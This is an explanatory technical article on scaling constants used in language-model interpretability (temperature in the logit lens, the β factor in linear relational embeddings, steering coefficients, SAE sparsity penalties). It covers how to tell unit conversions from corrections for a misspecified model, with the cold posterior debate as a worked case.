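# Hand-tuned scaling constants in interpretability methods and what they conceal

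## The four scaling constants and where each enters a language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, researchers study vectors, which are long lists of numbers that the network computes for every piece of text at every layer. Some methods turn these vectors into something readable, and others change them to alter what the model writes. Many of these methods contain a scaling constant, a single number that multiplies one part of the method. The researcher sets this number, often by trying values until the method works.

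Four of these constants are common. Temperature controls how sharp a prediction looks when researchers read it out of a model's middle layers. A factor, β, scales a linear map that approximates part of the network. A steering coefficient, α, sets how strongly an added vector pushes the model towards some behaviour. A sparsity penalty, λ, controls how few components an autoencoder uses to describe a vector. Such a constant may only set units or strength, or it may be needed because the method describes the network wrongly, in which case it hides the error.

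### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector at each token position. Every layer reads from and adds to this vector, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as holding little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer. By the last layer, a fixed matrix can convert it into the next-token prediction.

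Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

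No layer overwrites anything, so the vector at layer $\ell$ is the original token embedding plus the sum of every addition so far. The survey leaves one detail out of these formulas for simplicity. Attention and the MLP each work on a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, while the stream itself keeps whatever length it has. (A single stream is the standard design, but not the only one: *GHC* (2026) describes networks that keep several in parallel, and reports that several recent large models use a simplified version.)

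After the last layer the vector passes through one more normalization and then through the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, and temperature $T$ enters here:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only three tokens exist and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At $T = 2$ they flatten to 51, 31 and 19, and at $T = 0.5$ they sharpen to 87, 12 and 2. The order never changes, because dividing by a positive number preserves order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that for a single prediction the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, rises with temperature. They also distinguish two ways of choosing the value. Someone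 calibrating a classifier fits it to labelled data, so that the stated probabilities match what happens. Someone generating text mostly sets it by hand. (They write temperature as a multiplier $\beta = 1/T$, a letter that the literature on linear maps uses for something else.)

### Linear maps, affine maps and Jacobians

A linear map multiplies a vector by a matrix. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

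The linear map $W$ sends (1, 1) to (2, 2), and doubling the input doubles the output. An affine map also adds a fixed vector, the bias. With $b = (-1, 0)$, the map $Ws + b$ sends (1, 1) to (1, 2). Doubling the input no longer doubles the output, because the bias stays the same.

A transformer computes neither. But close to any one point a smooth function looks affine, and the Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, supplies the $W$. Consider $F(x, y) = (x^2, x + y)$. Its Jacobian has rows $(2x, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which at the point $s_0 = (1, 1)$ is exactly the matrix above. The first-order Taylor approximation is then

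$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b, \qquad b = F(s_0) - Ws_0,$$

and since $F(1, 1) = (1, 2)$, the bias comes out as $(-1, 0)$ again. At (1.1, 1) the approximation gives (1.2, 2.1), against a true value of (1.21, 2.1). At (3, 1) it gives (5, 4), and the truth is (9, 4). The first coordinate has risen by 8 where the map predicts 4. Anyone looking only at that coordinate would want to multiply $W$ by 2. Doing so corrects the predicted change there and spoils the one in the second coordinate, which was right already.

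### The four formulas

Temperature matters to interpretability because researchers apply the end of the network to vectors from its middle. In the logit lens, the simplest such method, they take a middle-layer vector $h_\ell$, push it through the final normalization and the unembedding as if it had come from the last layer, and see which tokens score highest. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the vector by $J_\ell$, a Jacobian that says how a small change at layer $\ell$ shifts the last-layer vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over positions and a thousand texts:

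$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Neither formula has a temperature written in it, which amounts to setting $T = 1$.

The constant β belongs to a method for facts. A language model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" must get from a vector $s$ for the subject, Miles Davis, to a last-layer vector that predicts the object, trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether an affine map could replace all the computation in between. For each relation, such as "plays the instrument", they computed the Jacobian and the bias at eight example subjects and averaged both. The result is a linear relational embedding, or LRE, which they then tried on new subjects. The averaged Jacobian turned out to underestimate how much the output changes from one subject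 to another, so they made it steeper:

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b, \qquad \beta > 1.$$

To steer a model, a researcher averages the residual-stream vectors from texts that show some behaviour, does the same for texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector $v$. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The hope is that each direction corresponds to one recognizable concept. The encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of non-negative feature activations, one per dictionary entry and mostly zero; the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

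$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalizes the use of features. A count of active features would be a more natural penalty, but as Barez and colleagues explain, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot use it. Designers also fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every direction, which would reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity.

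| Constant | Formula | What it multiplies | Who sets it | What they tune it to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature $T$ | $\text{softmax}(z/T)$ | Every logit, by $1/T$ | The researcher or user, by hand or by a fit to labelled data | The match between probabilities and outcomes, or the variety of generated text |
| $\beta$ | $\beta Ws + b$ | The matrix term, not the bias | The researcher, once per language model | Agreement between two scores: how often the map predicts the model's own top token, and how often edits computed from the map succeed |
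| Steering coefficient $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha v$ | The added vector, not the model's own | The researcher or user, while the model runs | The change in behaviour, short of damage to other abilities |
| Sparsity penalty $\lambda$ | error $+\ \lambda \sum_i z_i$ | The sum of feature activations, not the error | The researcher, before training the SAE | The balance between few active features and accurate reconstruction |

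### What normalization hides

Whether anyone can observe one of these constants at all depends on where it sits relative to a normalization layer. The usual kind in current transformers is RMSNorm, which, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDNORM*, point out, discards the length of its input. It divides a vector $y$ by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

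$$\text{RMSNorm}(y)_i = g_i\,\frac{y_i}{\text{RMS}(y)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i y_i^2}.$$

Multiplying $y$ by 3 also multiplies its root mean square by 3, so the two factors cancel. *DyLLM* (2026) gives this proof for any positive multiplier. The cancellation also holds for the older LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation fails for vectors with near-zero length. A readout that begins with either normalization is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying its whole input by a positive number doesn't change its output.

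Multiplying only part of the input can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the vector entering the readout is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 4), all gains equal 1, and the two coordinates after normalization are the logits of two tokens. The sum (3, 4) normalizes to (0.85, 1.13), so the second token has the higher logit. Tripling the whole sum to (9, 12) gives the same result. Tripling only the first summand gives (9, 4), which normalizes to (1.29, 0.57), so the first token now has the higher logit. Real models have the same structure with more terms. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes a model's logits as the unembedding applied to one normalized sum of the embeddings and the outputs of every attention and MLP module, so enlarging any one term shrinks the relative share of all the others.

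There is a closer link between normalization and temperature than the formulas suggest. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the learned gain can move out of the normalization and into the rows of the unembedding without changing any logit. For RMSNorm, what remains is

$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h}{\text{RMS}(h)},$$

where $u_t$ is the adjusted row for token $t$. The denominator is the same for every token, so it acts exactly as a temperature would, only one that the network computes afresh for each vector. Take the final normalization away and the ranking of tokens stays as it was, but the length of $h$ now decides how confident the prediction looks.

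*Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how the scale of the last hidden vector affects prediction error in a trained model of 1.4 billion parameters. The experimenters multiplied the vector by factors from 0.1 to 10 just before the readout. With the normalization in place, the error stayed almost constant. When the readout received the same vectors without normalization, the error depended sharply on the factor.

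Multiplying the Jacobian lens matrix $J_\ell$ by 3, or by 0.01, has no observable effect, because the normalization that follows cancels the factor. Temperature is applied after the normalization, so nothing cancels it, but it cannot change which tokens rank highest. A researcher who lists only the top tokens can therefore ignore it. Temperature does matter for *TriLens* (2026), which looks for signs of hallucination in the entropy of logit-lens predictions at every layer, because setting $T = 2$ would change all of those entropies.

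β multiplies one of two summands, and it can decide the answer. At $\beta = 0$ only the bias remains, and the map predicts the same object for every subject; as β grows, the bias matters less and less. If there were no bias, β would vanish from view. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tests just such a map, the averaged Jacobian alone, and finds that it does nearly as well as the affine version on relations such as those between forms of a word. The final normalization would cancel any β placed in front of it.

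α also multiplies one summand, so its effect depends on what it joins. Adding $3 \times (1, 0)$ to the vector (0, 4) tilts it by 37 degrees and lengthens it from 4 to 5. Adding the same thing to (0, 40) tilts it by 4 degrees. Residual-stream vectors vary a good deal in length between layers and between model families, and for that reason *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) states α as a fraction of the length of the vector it modifies. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps a raw coefficient but also reports the size of the push relative to the typical length at that layer. Even a relative coefficient does two jobs at once, since, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, stress, adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the sum.

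λ does not act through a normalization layer, but here too only relative scale matters. Tripling the penalty moves the minimum of the training objective unless the squared error is tripled as well. λ also depends on units. If every vector $h$ becomes three times longer, the squared error grows ninefold and the activations only threefold, so λ must triple to give the same dictionary. This dependence on units is not evidence that the autoencoder misdescribes the network.

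β is harder to dismiss. Taylor's formula has no free multiplier, so the right value of β would be 1 if the network were affine over the subjects in question. An undated, unsigned page of working notes titled *Explain/get rid of β*, which uses the same notation as the LRE paper, lists a series of attempts to explain or remove β by computing the bias differently or equalizing the lengths of the output vectors. Nearly all end with the conclusion that the map still needs β. Some entries describe shrinking the bias instead of enlarging the matrix term, and one item is a question about whether to do the reverse. The choice doesn't affect the predicted token, because $\beta Ws + b$ equals β times $Ws + b/\beta$ and the final normalization removes the common factor.

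A correction factor is a constant that a method needs because its assumptions give the wrong size for some quantity. That size may be the only error, or the method may assume a form that the network does not have, as the affine map did for $x^2$. Statisticians call the second case misspecification. A correction factor can improve the score in either case, so a good score after tuning does not distinguish them. When does the need for a correction factor show that a method misdescribes the network?

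## How to tell a change of units from a correction for a wrong model

A multiplier can have four roles in a formula, and only one of them is evidence that the formula is wrong. Suppose a driver predicts how much fuel a trip will use by multiplying the distance by a constant.

Suppose a driver predicts the fuel needed for a trip by multiplying the distance by the litres the car burns per kilometre. That rate is a real quantity, which the driver can estimate from past trips. If the map gives distances in miles, the driver also needs a factor of 1.609 to convert them to kilometres. If the driver also wants to arrive early, and picks a speed by minimizing litres of fuel plus some number times the hours on the road, that number expresses a preference between saving fuel and saving time. Now suppose the past trips were all in city traffic and the next one is on a motorway. The prediction comes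 out too high, so the driver multiplies it by 0.7. This factor corrects an error in the formula, which treats consumption per kilometre as fixed when it depends on speed.

Even a correct formula can need a constant to convert units, encode a preference or supply an estimate, so only a constant that corrects the formula's form indicates a misspecified model.

One constant often has two roles. The steering coefficient α sets how strong a push the researcher wants, and it also converts units, since residual-stream vectors differ in length from layer to layer. The sparsity penalty λ reflects a preference for sparsity, but it also makes an autoencoder underestimate its feature activations. A temperature fitted to labelled data estimates how overconfident a classifier is. β is the constant most likely to be correcting for a wrong model.

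Estimating a parameter is easy to confuse with correcting for a wrong model, because both can involve adjusting a number until predictions match data. Engineers face this problem when they tune a computer simulation to measurements. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. Parametric discrepancy comes from a wrong value of the tuned parameter and disappears when the value is right. Intrinsic discrepancy comes from unrealistic assumptions or simplifications in the simulation. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) allows for the possibility that some intrinsic discrepancy remains even at the best parameter values.

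Ignoring an intrinsic gap can also bias the tuned parameter, as *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) warns. A driver who fits one constant to a mix of city and motorway trips, for example, gets a number that is wrong for both. The paper's remedy is to add many kinds of artificial error to simulated outputs and train the calibration procedure on the result, so that it learns which features of the data still reveal the true value.

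### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a system's true response to an input x is tanh(x), which rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape, steep near zero and almost flat beyond 2. A researcher measures the slope at x = 1.5 as 0.181 and uses it to predict changes elsewhere, as an interpretability method might use a Jacobian. The table shows the average slope over several ranges and the factor that would scale 0.181 to match it.

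| Range of x | Average slope | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 0.603 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.443 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.287 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 to 1.5 | 0.198 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 to 1.85 | 0.182 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.081 | 0.45 |

Someone who tests only on the range from 0 to 1.5 will find that 3.3 works well, because the corrected line starts from the true value at 1.5 and reaches zero where tanh does. Between those points it is less accurate, giving 0.45 at 0.75, where the true value is 0.64. Beyond 1.5, the correction can make the estimate worse. At 2.5 the corrected line gives 1.51, although tanh never reaches 1, while the uncorrected slope gives 1.09, much closer to the true 0.99.

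If the response were a straight line and a units mistake in recording x made the slope 3.3 times too small, every row of the table would show 3.3.

### Five tests

**Can anyone predict or measure the value independently?** Researchers can look up a conversion factor in a table of units and check an estimate of a real quantity with a second instrument. A preference has no true value to check. Whether they can predict a correction for a wrong model depends on how well they understand the response. Anyone who knows that the response is tanh can calculate 3.3 from the range alone, without tuning. If the tuned value agrees, that is good evidence that curvature is the reason the constant is needed. A value found only by maximizing a score could be any of these four.

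**Does the same factor work for every use of the model?** It would if the mistake were only one of units. Here the right factor is 3.3 for the total change between 0 and 1.5, 1 for the effect of a tiny nudge at 1.5, and 2.4 for finding the input that produces an output of 0.5. If the researcher uses 3.3 for that last task, the line gives x = 0.83, where the real output is 0.68.

**Is the value stable across inputs, layers and networks?** The factor in the table clearly fails this test, but only because the trials cover different ranges. If every trial had run from 0 to 1.5, the factor would have looked constant. Stability is therefore weak evidence unless the inputs vary in the respect that might matter. A factor that differs between two layers can still be a unit conversion if their vectors have different lengths, but it should then change in line with the measured lengths.

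**Does the factor go to 1 when you fix the suspect assumption?** Here that assumption is straightness, which nearly holds over a short stretch of a curve. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.5, then 1.0, then 1.4 reduces the factor from 3.3 to 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1. This test is the most informative of the five because it checks one named explanation at a time. However, a factor of 1 on a single range does not prove that the form is right. Between 1.2 and 1.85 the factor is also 1, but only because the steeper and flatter parts of the curve happen to balance.

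**Does performance depend sharply on the value?** Predicting x = 0, 0.5 and 2.5 from 1.5 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.40 without correction. With one shared factor for all three, the error falls to 0.25 at the best value, about 2.45, and stays between 0.25 and 0.28 for every factor from 2 to 3. Two laboratories could publish 2 and 3 for the same system and both have good results, so the decimals mean little. The minimum error is also well above zero, whereas a pure units mistake would leave no error at the right factor, apart from noise in real data. A sharp optimum far from 1 shows that the method needs the constant, but not why.

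### The cold posterior debate

Researchers in Bayesian deep learning have argued since 2020 about a constant that theory fixes at 1. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of a network's weights, θ. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all settings instead, the posterior, and averages their predictions. The posterior combines a prior p(θ), the plausibility of each setting before any data, with a likelihood p(D | θ), the probability of the training data D under that setting. A temperature can sharpen or flatten the result:

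$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights, unlike the softmax temperature, which acts on logits. At T = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. Lowering T has the same effect as training on 1/T copies of the data and rescaling the prior, and as T approaches zero, only the most probable setting of the weights remains. If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average.

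Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that in practice Bayesian neural networks predicted better when the posterior's temperature, T, was set below 1. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. At T = 1 the Bayesian version classified 88.2 per cent of test images correctly, against 92.22 per cent for ordinary training. Lowering T below 0.1 improved its accuracy markedly, and even at T = 0.0001 it beat the ordinary network. For a classifier of IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They named the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

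The optimum is too broad for its exact position to count as a measurement. Wenzel and colleagues also found that cold temperatures were already common in earlier papers. One paper used a cold temperature because of a programming mistake, another inadvertently, and a third by counting the data five times.

Wenzel and colleagues listed three possible causes: the sampling procedure that approximates the posterior, the prior, and the likelihood. To check the sampler, they drew small networks from the prior and used them to generate artificial data, so that the model was correct by construction. T = 1 then gave the best predictions, both with their fast sampler and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method without the fast sampler's bias. This ruled out the sampler as the cause, at least for networks of up to three layers with ten units each.

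The prior looked worse. They had used the standard one, an independent bell curve for each weight, and a typical network drawn from it assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. But no width they tried for the bell curve removed the effect. They concluded that the prior was implicated but might not be the only cause.

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) attributes cold posteriors to a wrong likelihood. People who build image datasets often throw out ambiguous pictures. Suppose they keep a picture only when all S labellers agree. If one labeller would choose label y with probability p, then all S choose it with probability $p^S$. Each label therefore counts as S labels, which has the same effect on the likelihood as setting the temperature T to 1/S. On this account, temperature estimates a real quantity, the number of labellers,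 which someone could look up.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested whether curation causes the cold posterior effect. They could not look up the number because the published descriptions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) do not give it. Both datasets had been curated, but with unmodified training images, T = 1 was close to the best temperature on each. They then simulated labellers with a trained network and kept only the images on which all the simulated labellers agreed. Cold posteriors helped only when the test images were filtered this way as well as the training images. So curation can cause the effect, but it did not cause the one that Wenzel and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10.

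Data augmentation was a better explanation for that result. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, which the standard likelihood doesn't properly account for. Wenzel and colleagues had suspected this and retrained without augmentation. In the same experiment, they also replaced batch normalization, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it. Cooling then raised accuracy only from 87.1 to 87.8 per cent and did not improve cross-entropy, the usual measure of how good the predicted probabilities are. They called the outcome slightly inconclusive.

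Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, changed the two ingredients separately, using the code from the original study. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Normalization | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 |
| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 |
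| Filter response | No | 84.27 | 80.84 |

With augmentation, cooling adds about four points under either normalization, but without augmentation it loses between 1.7 and 3.4 points. In this repair test, removing the suspected cause, augmentation, also removes the need for a constant below 1.

The film-review result seemed to contradict this explanation, since it involved no augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings and got 85.5 per cent at T = 1, where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81. They also ran their own large-scale Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the reviews, and accuracy was highest at T = 1 among the temperatures they tried. They concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of augmentation.

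Augmentation could call for a lower temperature because ten altered copies of a picture contain more information than one picture but less than ten different ones. Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved for simplified cases that temperature stands in for the effective sample size, the number of independent pictures the copies are worth. So the constant estimates a real quantity, but the model needs it only because its likelihood treats the copies wrongly. This explanation is incomplete, because Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, worked out principled ways to include augmentation, and the effect can persist even with those.

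A bad prior also remained a possible cause. Noci and colleagues pointed out that the likelihood has one term per training image while the prior counts once, so a bad prior should do the most harm when there are few images. They trained on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096, without augmentation. Cold posteriors helped, and helped more as the subset shrank. Curation cannot explain this trend, because a random subset was labelled the same way as the full dataset and would have the same best temperature if curation were the cause. Because each of three causes could produce the effect alone, they suggested that cold posteriors may be "a symptom with many causes" and expected no simple fix.

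A fourth cause lies in the approximation that many practitioners use. Mean-field variational inference treats every weight as independent of the others, so it takes little computation. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied it in linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. In this setting, the exact answer is available for comparison, and temperature multiplies the approximation's variance.

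A small case of their theory shows the trouble. Take two weights, and training inputs whose two coordinates are always equal. Suppose the exact posterior variance is 0.1 along the direction of the data and 1 at right angles to it. The mean-field approximation must use one variance d for both, and their formula gives

$$\frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.1} + \frac{1}{1}\right) = 5.5, \qquad d \approx 0.18.$$

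This is too large for inputs like the training data, and T = 0.55 corrects it. It is too small for inputs at right angles to the training data, where the correction is T = 5.5. As in the tanh table, a single constant would have to correct errors in opposite directions. With 1,024 weights and the same two variances, the correction is T = 0.10 for familiar inputs and almost exactly 1 for unfamiliar ones. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression datasets. By every measure they used, the best temperature for familiar data was below 1. Unfamiliar data always needed a higher temperature, often above 1.

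Izmailov and colleagues had also found that the best temperature depends on the use, though the difference went in the opposite direction. At T = 1, a network trained on clean handwritten digits did well on clean test digits, but its accuracy fell much faster than an ordinary network's when noise was added. Cooling to T = 0.001 eliminated this difference in accuracy.

In November 2026 the inference approximation looked like the largest factor in practice. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven inference methods and four families of prior on three image datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. They left out data augmentation to avoid confounding the results. The curves hardly changed with the family of prior but changed a great deal with the inference method. Mean-field methods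 gained clearly from cooling, while methods that train a group of interacting networks gained little.

Their result does not rule out the prior as a cause of the effect, since they tried only simple families of priors with fixed settings. They also note that earlier work, using a sampler that needs more compute, had weakened the effect with heavier-tailed priors. They recommend that practitioners choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on held-out data before searching among simple priors.

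Nobody has a single complete explanation for cold posteriors. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) said this in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, and later work has added a cause without eliminating the others. The question of what causes cold posteriors turned out to be badly posed, because the answer depends on the network, dataset and approximation. Researchers made progress by changing one of these at a time and observing how the best temperature changed.

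A constant of 1 does not necessarily mean that the model is right. The doctoral thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to cold posteriors (T below 1) only when the resulting posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data too loosely. A wrong model that overfits can need T above 1, and presumably some wrong models fall in between and need no correction.

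### What a badly scaled approximation can still get right

The thesis also defends tuning by showing that a cooled posterior is a proper Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood that depend on T. Someone who tunes T is therefore choosing among models, some of which may be less wrong than the original. This result greatly weakens the objection that any T other than 1 breaks the rules of probability.

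A stronger defence is that an approximation can have the wrong scale and be right about everything else. In the regression problem of Odgers and colleagues, the mean-field approximation has exactly the correct mean at every temperature, so its central prediction is right for every input and only the stated uncertainty needs adjusting. The slope of tanh at 1.5 also has the right sign for the whole curve, since raising x always raises the response. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two interventions pushes an output up and which pushes it down. A uniform scale error also preserves rankings, so fuel estimates that are all 40 per cent too high still show which trip needs more fuel.

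It is harder to defend a tuned method on the ground that its direction is right when the prediction is a vector, because the components can be wrong by different amounts. Suppose a system has two outputs, each the tanh of its own input, and the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5. Using the slopes at those points to predict the effect of setting both inputs to zero gives falls of 0.27 and 0.39 in the outputs. The true falls are 0.91 and 0.46. The first prediction needs to be multiplied by 3.3 and the second by 1.2, so no single constant can correct both. The predicted change points 28 degrees away from the true one, and multiplying the whole prediction by a positive constant doesn't change that angle. Anyone who defends a tuned method this way can therefore test the claim by measuring the angle between the predicted and actual changes.

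## Temperature and normalization when reading predictions from middle layers

Applying a language model's output layer to a middle-layer vector assumes that the vector already resembles a last-layer vector. A temperature can correct how confident the resulting readout looks, but it can't change which token ranks first. It is therefore enough when only the scale of the logits is wrong. It won't help if the middle layers store a concept in a different direction, or if the readout favours some tokens regardless of the text.

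### The logit lens step by step

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 as a way to get a prediction from a middle layer by skipping the layers after it. With the text "The capital of France is", for example, a researcher might take the last token's vector at layer 20 and convert it directly into a prediction of the next token. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), these predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

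Researchers usually read predictions at every layer and position and plot them as a heatmap. According to *PatchLens* (2026), each cell conventionally holds the top token and one number, which may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. Applying a temperature changes the probability and the entropy but not the rank.

Take a toy model with three tokens and 30 layers, in which the lens gives the same ranking at layers 10, 20 and 30 but larger and larger logits:

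| Layer | Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 0.5 | Entropy, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| 20 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 30 | (4, 2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Suppose someone says that a model "becomes confident" once its top probability passes 0.8. The same model could pass that threshold at layer 30 with T = 1 and at layer 20 with T = 0.5.

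The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is just as sensitive to temperature. Between the model's actual output (layer 30 at T = 1) and the lens at layer 20, it is 0.12, but it drops to zero if T is set to 0.5 for layer 20 alone. A plot of KL divergence by layer therefore mixes whether the model has reached its final answer with whether the logits have reached their final size.

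A wrong temperature can affect texts differently and so change how they compare. For example, logits of (0.5, 0, −10) give a top probability of 0.62 at T = 1, and logits of (1, 0, 0) give 0.58. At T = 0.5 the order reverses, with 0.73 for the first and 0.79 for the second. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a related result in trained classifiers, where two measures of confidence differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Dividing the logits by about 15 removed 66 per cent of that difference.

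This matters for tools that use the entropy itself. *ConfLayers* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation, chooses which layers to skip using each layer's confidence, defined as 1 minus the ratio of its entropy to the largest possible entropy. This formula has no temperature term, but for layer 20 in the table, the confidence is 0.24 at T = 1 and 0.60 at T = 0.5.

The hallucination detector *TriLens* applies the lens to the residual stream and, separately, to what each attention and MLP module adds to it. Because it applies the final normalization before the unembedding, a tiny vector and a huge one in the same direction get the same entropy. The entropy measures how concentrated the module's contribution is, but not how large it is. As written, the formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies the middle-layer vector by the unembedding without normalizing it, so a longer vector in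 the same direction gives a more confident prediction.

### Fitting a temperature instead of assuming one

A standard way to choose T for a classifier's final output is to take labelled examples that the network did not train on and pick the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability on average. Guo and colleagues popularized this method in 2017, when they found that modern neural networks were often overconfident.

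Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting T is easy because the average error is a convex function of 1/T, with a single lowest point as long as the classifier gets at least one example wrong. If it gets every example right, the best temperature is zero, because more confidence always reduces the error. A small set of easy examples can therefore produce a badly overconfident classifier. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used T = 1 as the null hypothesis in a test of calibration. A fitted T below 1 meant, in Cox's words, that "probabilities show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough".

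Their main new result concerns what else one could do to the logits. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$. Suppose such a correction never changes the top-scoring class, whatever logits go in. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it must then have the form

$$W = \tfrac{1}{T} I + \mathbf{1}a^\top, \qquad b = c\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The terms with $a$ and $c$ add the same number to every logit, and softmax ignores that, so only the temperature is left. Any linear correction that does more than a temperature has to change the top answer for some inputs.

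A lens's temperature T can be fitted to either of two targets. Fitting T to the true next tokens would show how far to trust the prediction at layer 20 as it stands. Fitting it to the model's own final distribution would show how much the remaining layers sharpen or flatten that prediction. Either would be simple to do, but published values fitted layer by layer for a language model's logit lens are hard to find. The most similar published work all differs in some important way.

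Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, do use a different temperature at each layer. Their aim is speed: early layers draft several tokens, and the full model then checks them, so the final text doesn't change. Early layers were often sure of wrong tokens, so they flattened the predictions with

$$T_\ell = 1 + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. A draft token counts as ready when its probability reaches 0.55. They chose 0.2 by trying values and watching the speed-up, so it is not an estimate of how overconfident the layers are. They also trained a small output head for each layer, which makes the readout something other than a logit lens.

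The temperature schedule also varies less than it appears to, because drafting stops at layer 10. In a 32-layer model, every temperature used is therefore between 1.14 and 1.19. A fixed temperature of about 1.15 would have nearly the same effect. A higher threshold would reproduce only part of it, because the temperature mostly penalizes predictions with a long tail of alternatives. T = 1.15 is equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.56 when the top token has one serious rival, but to 0.78 when it has a thousand equally weak ones.

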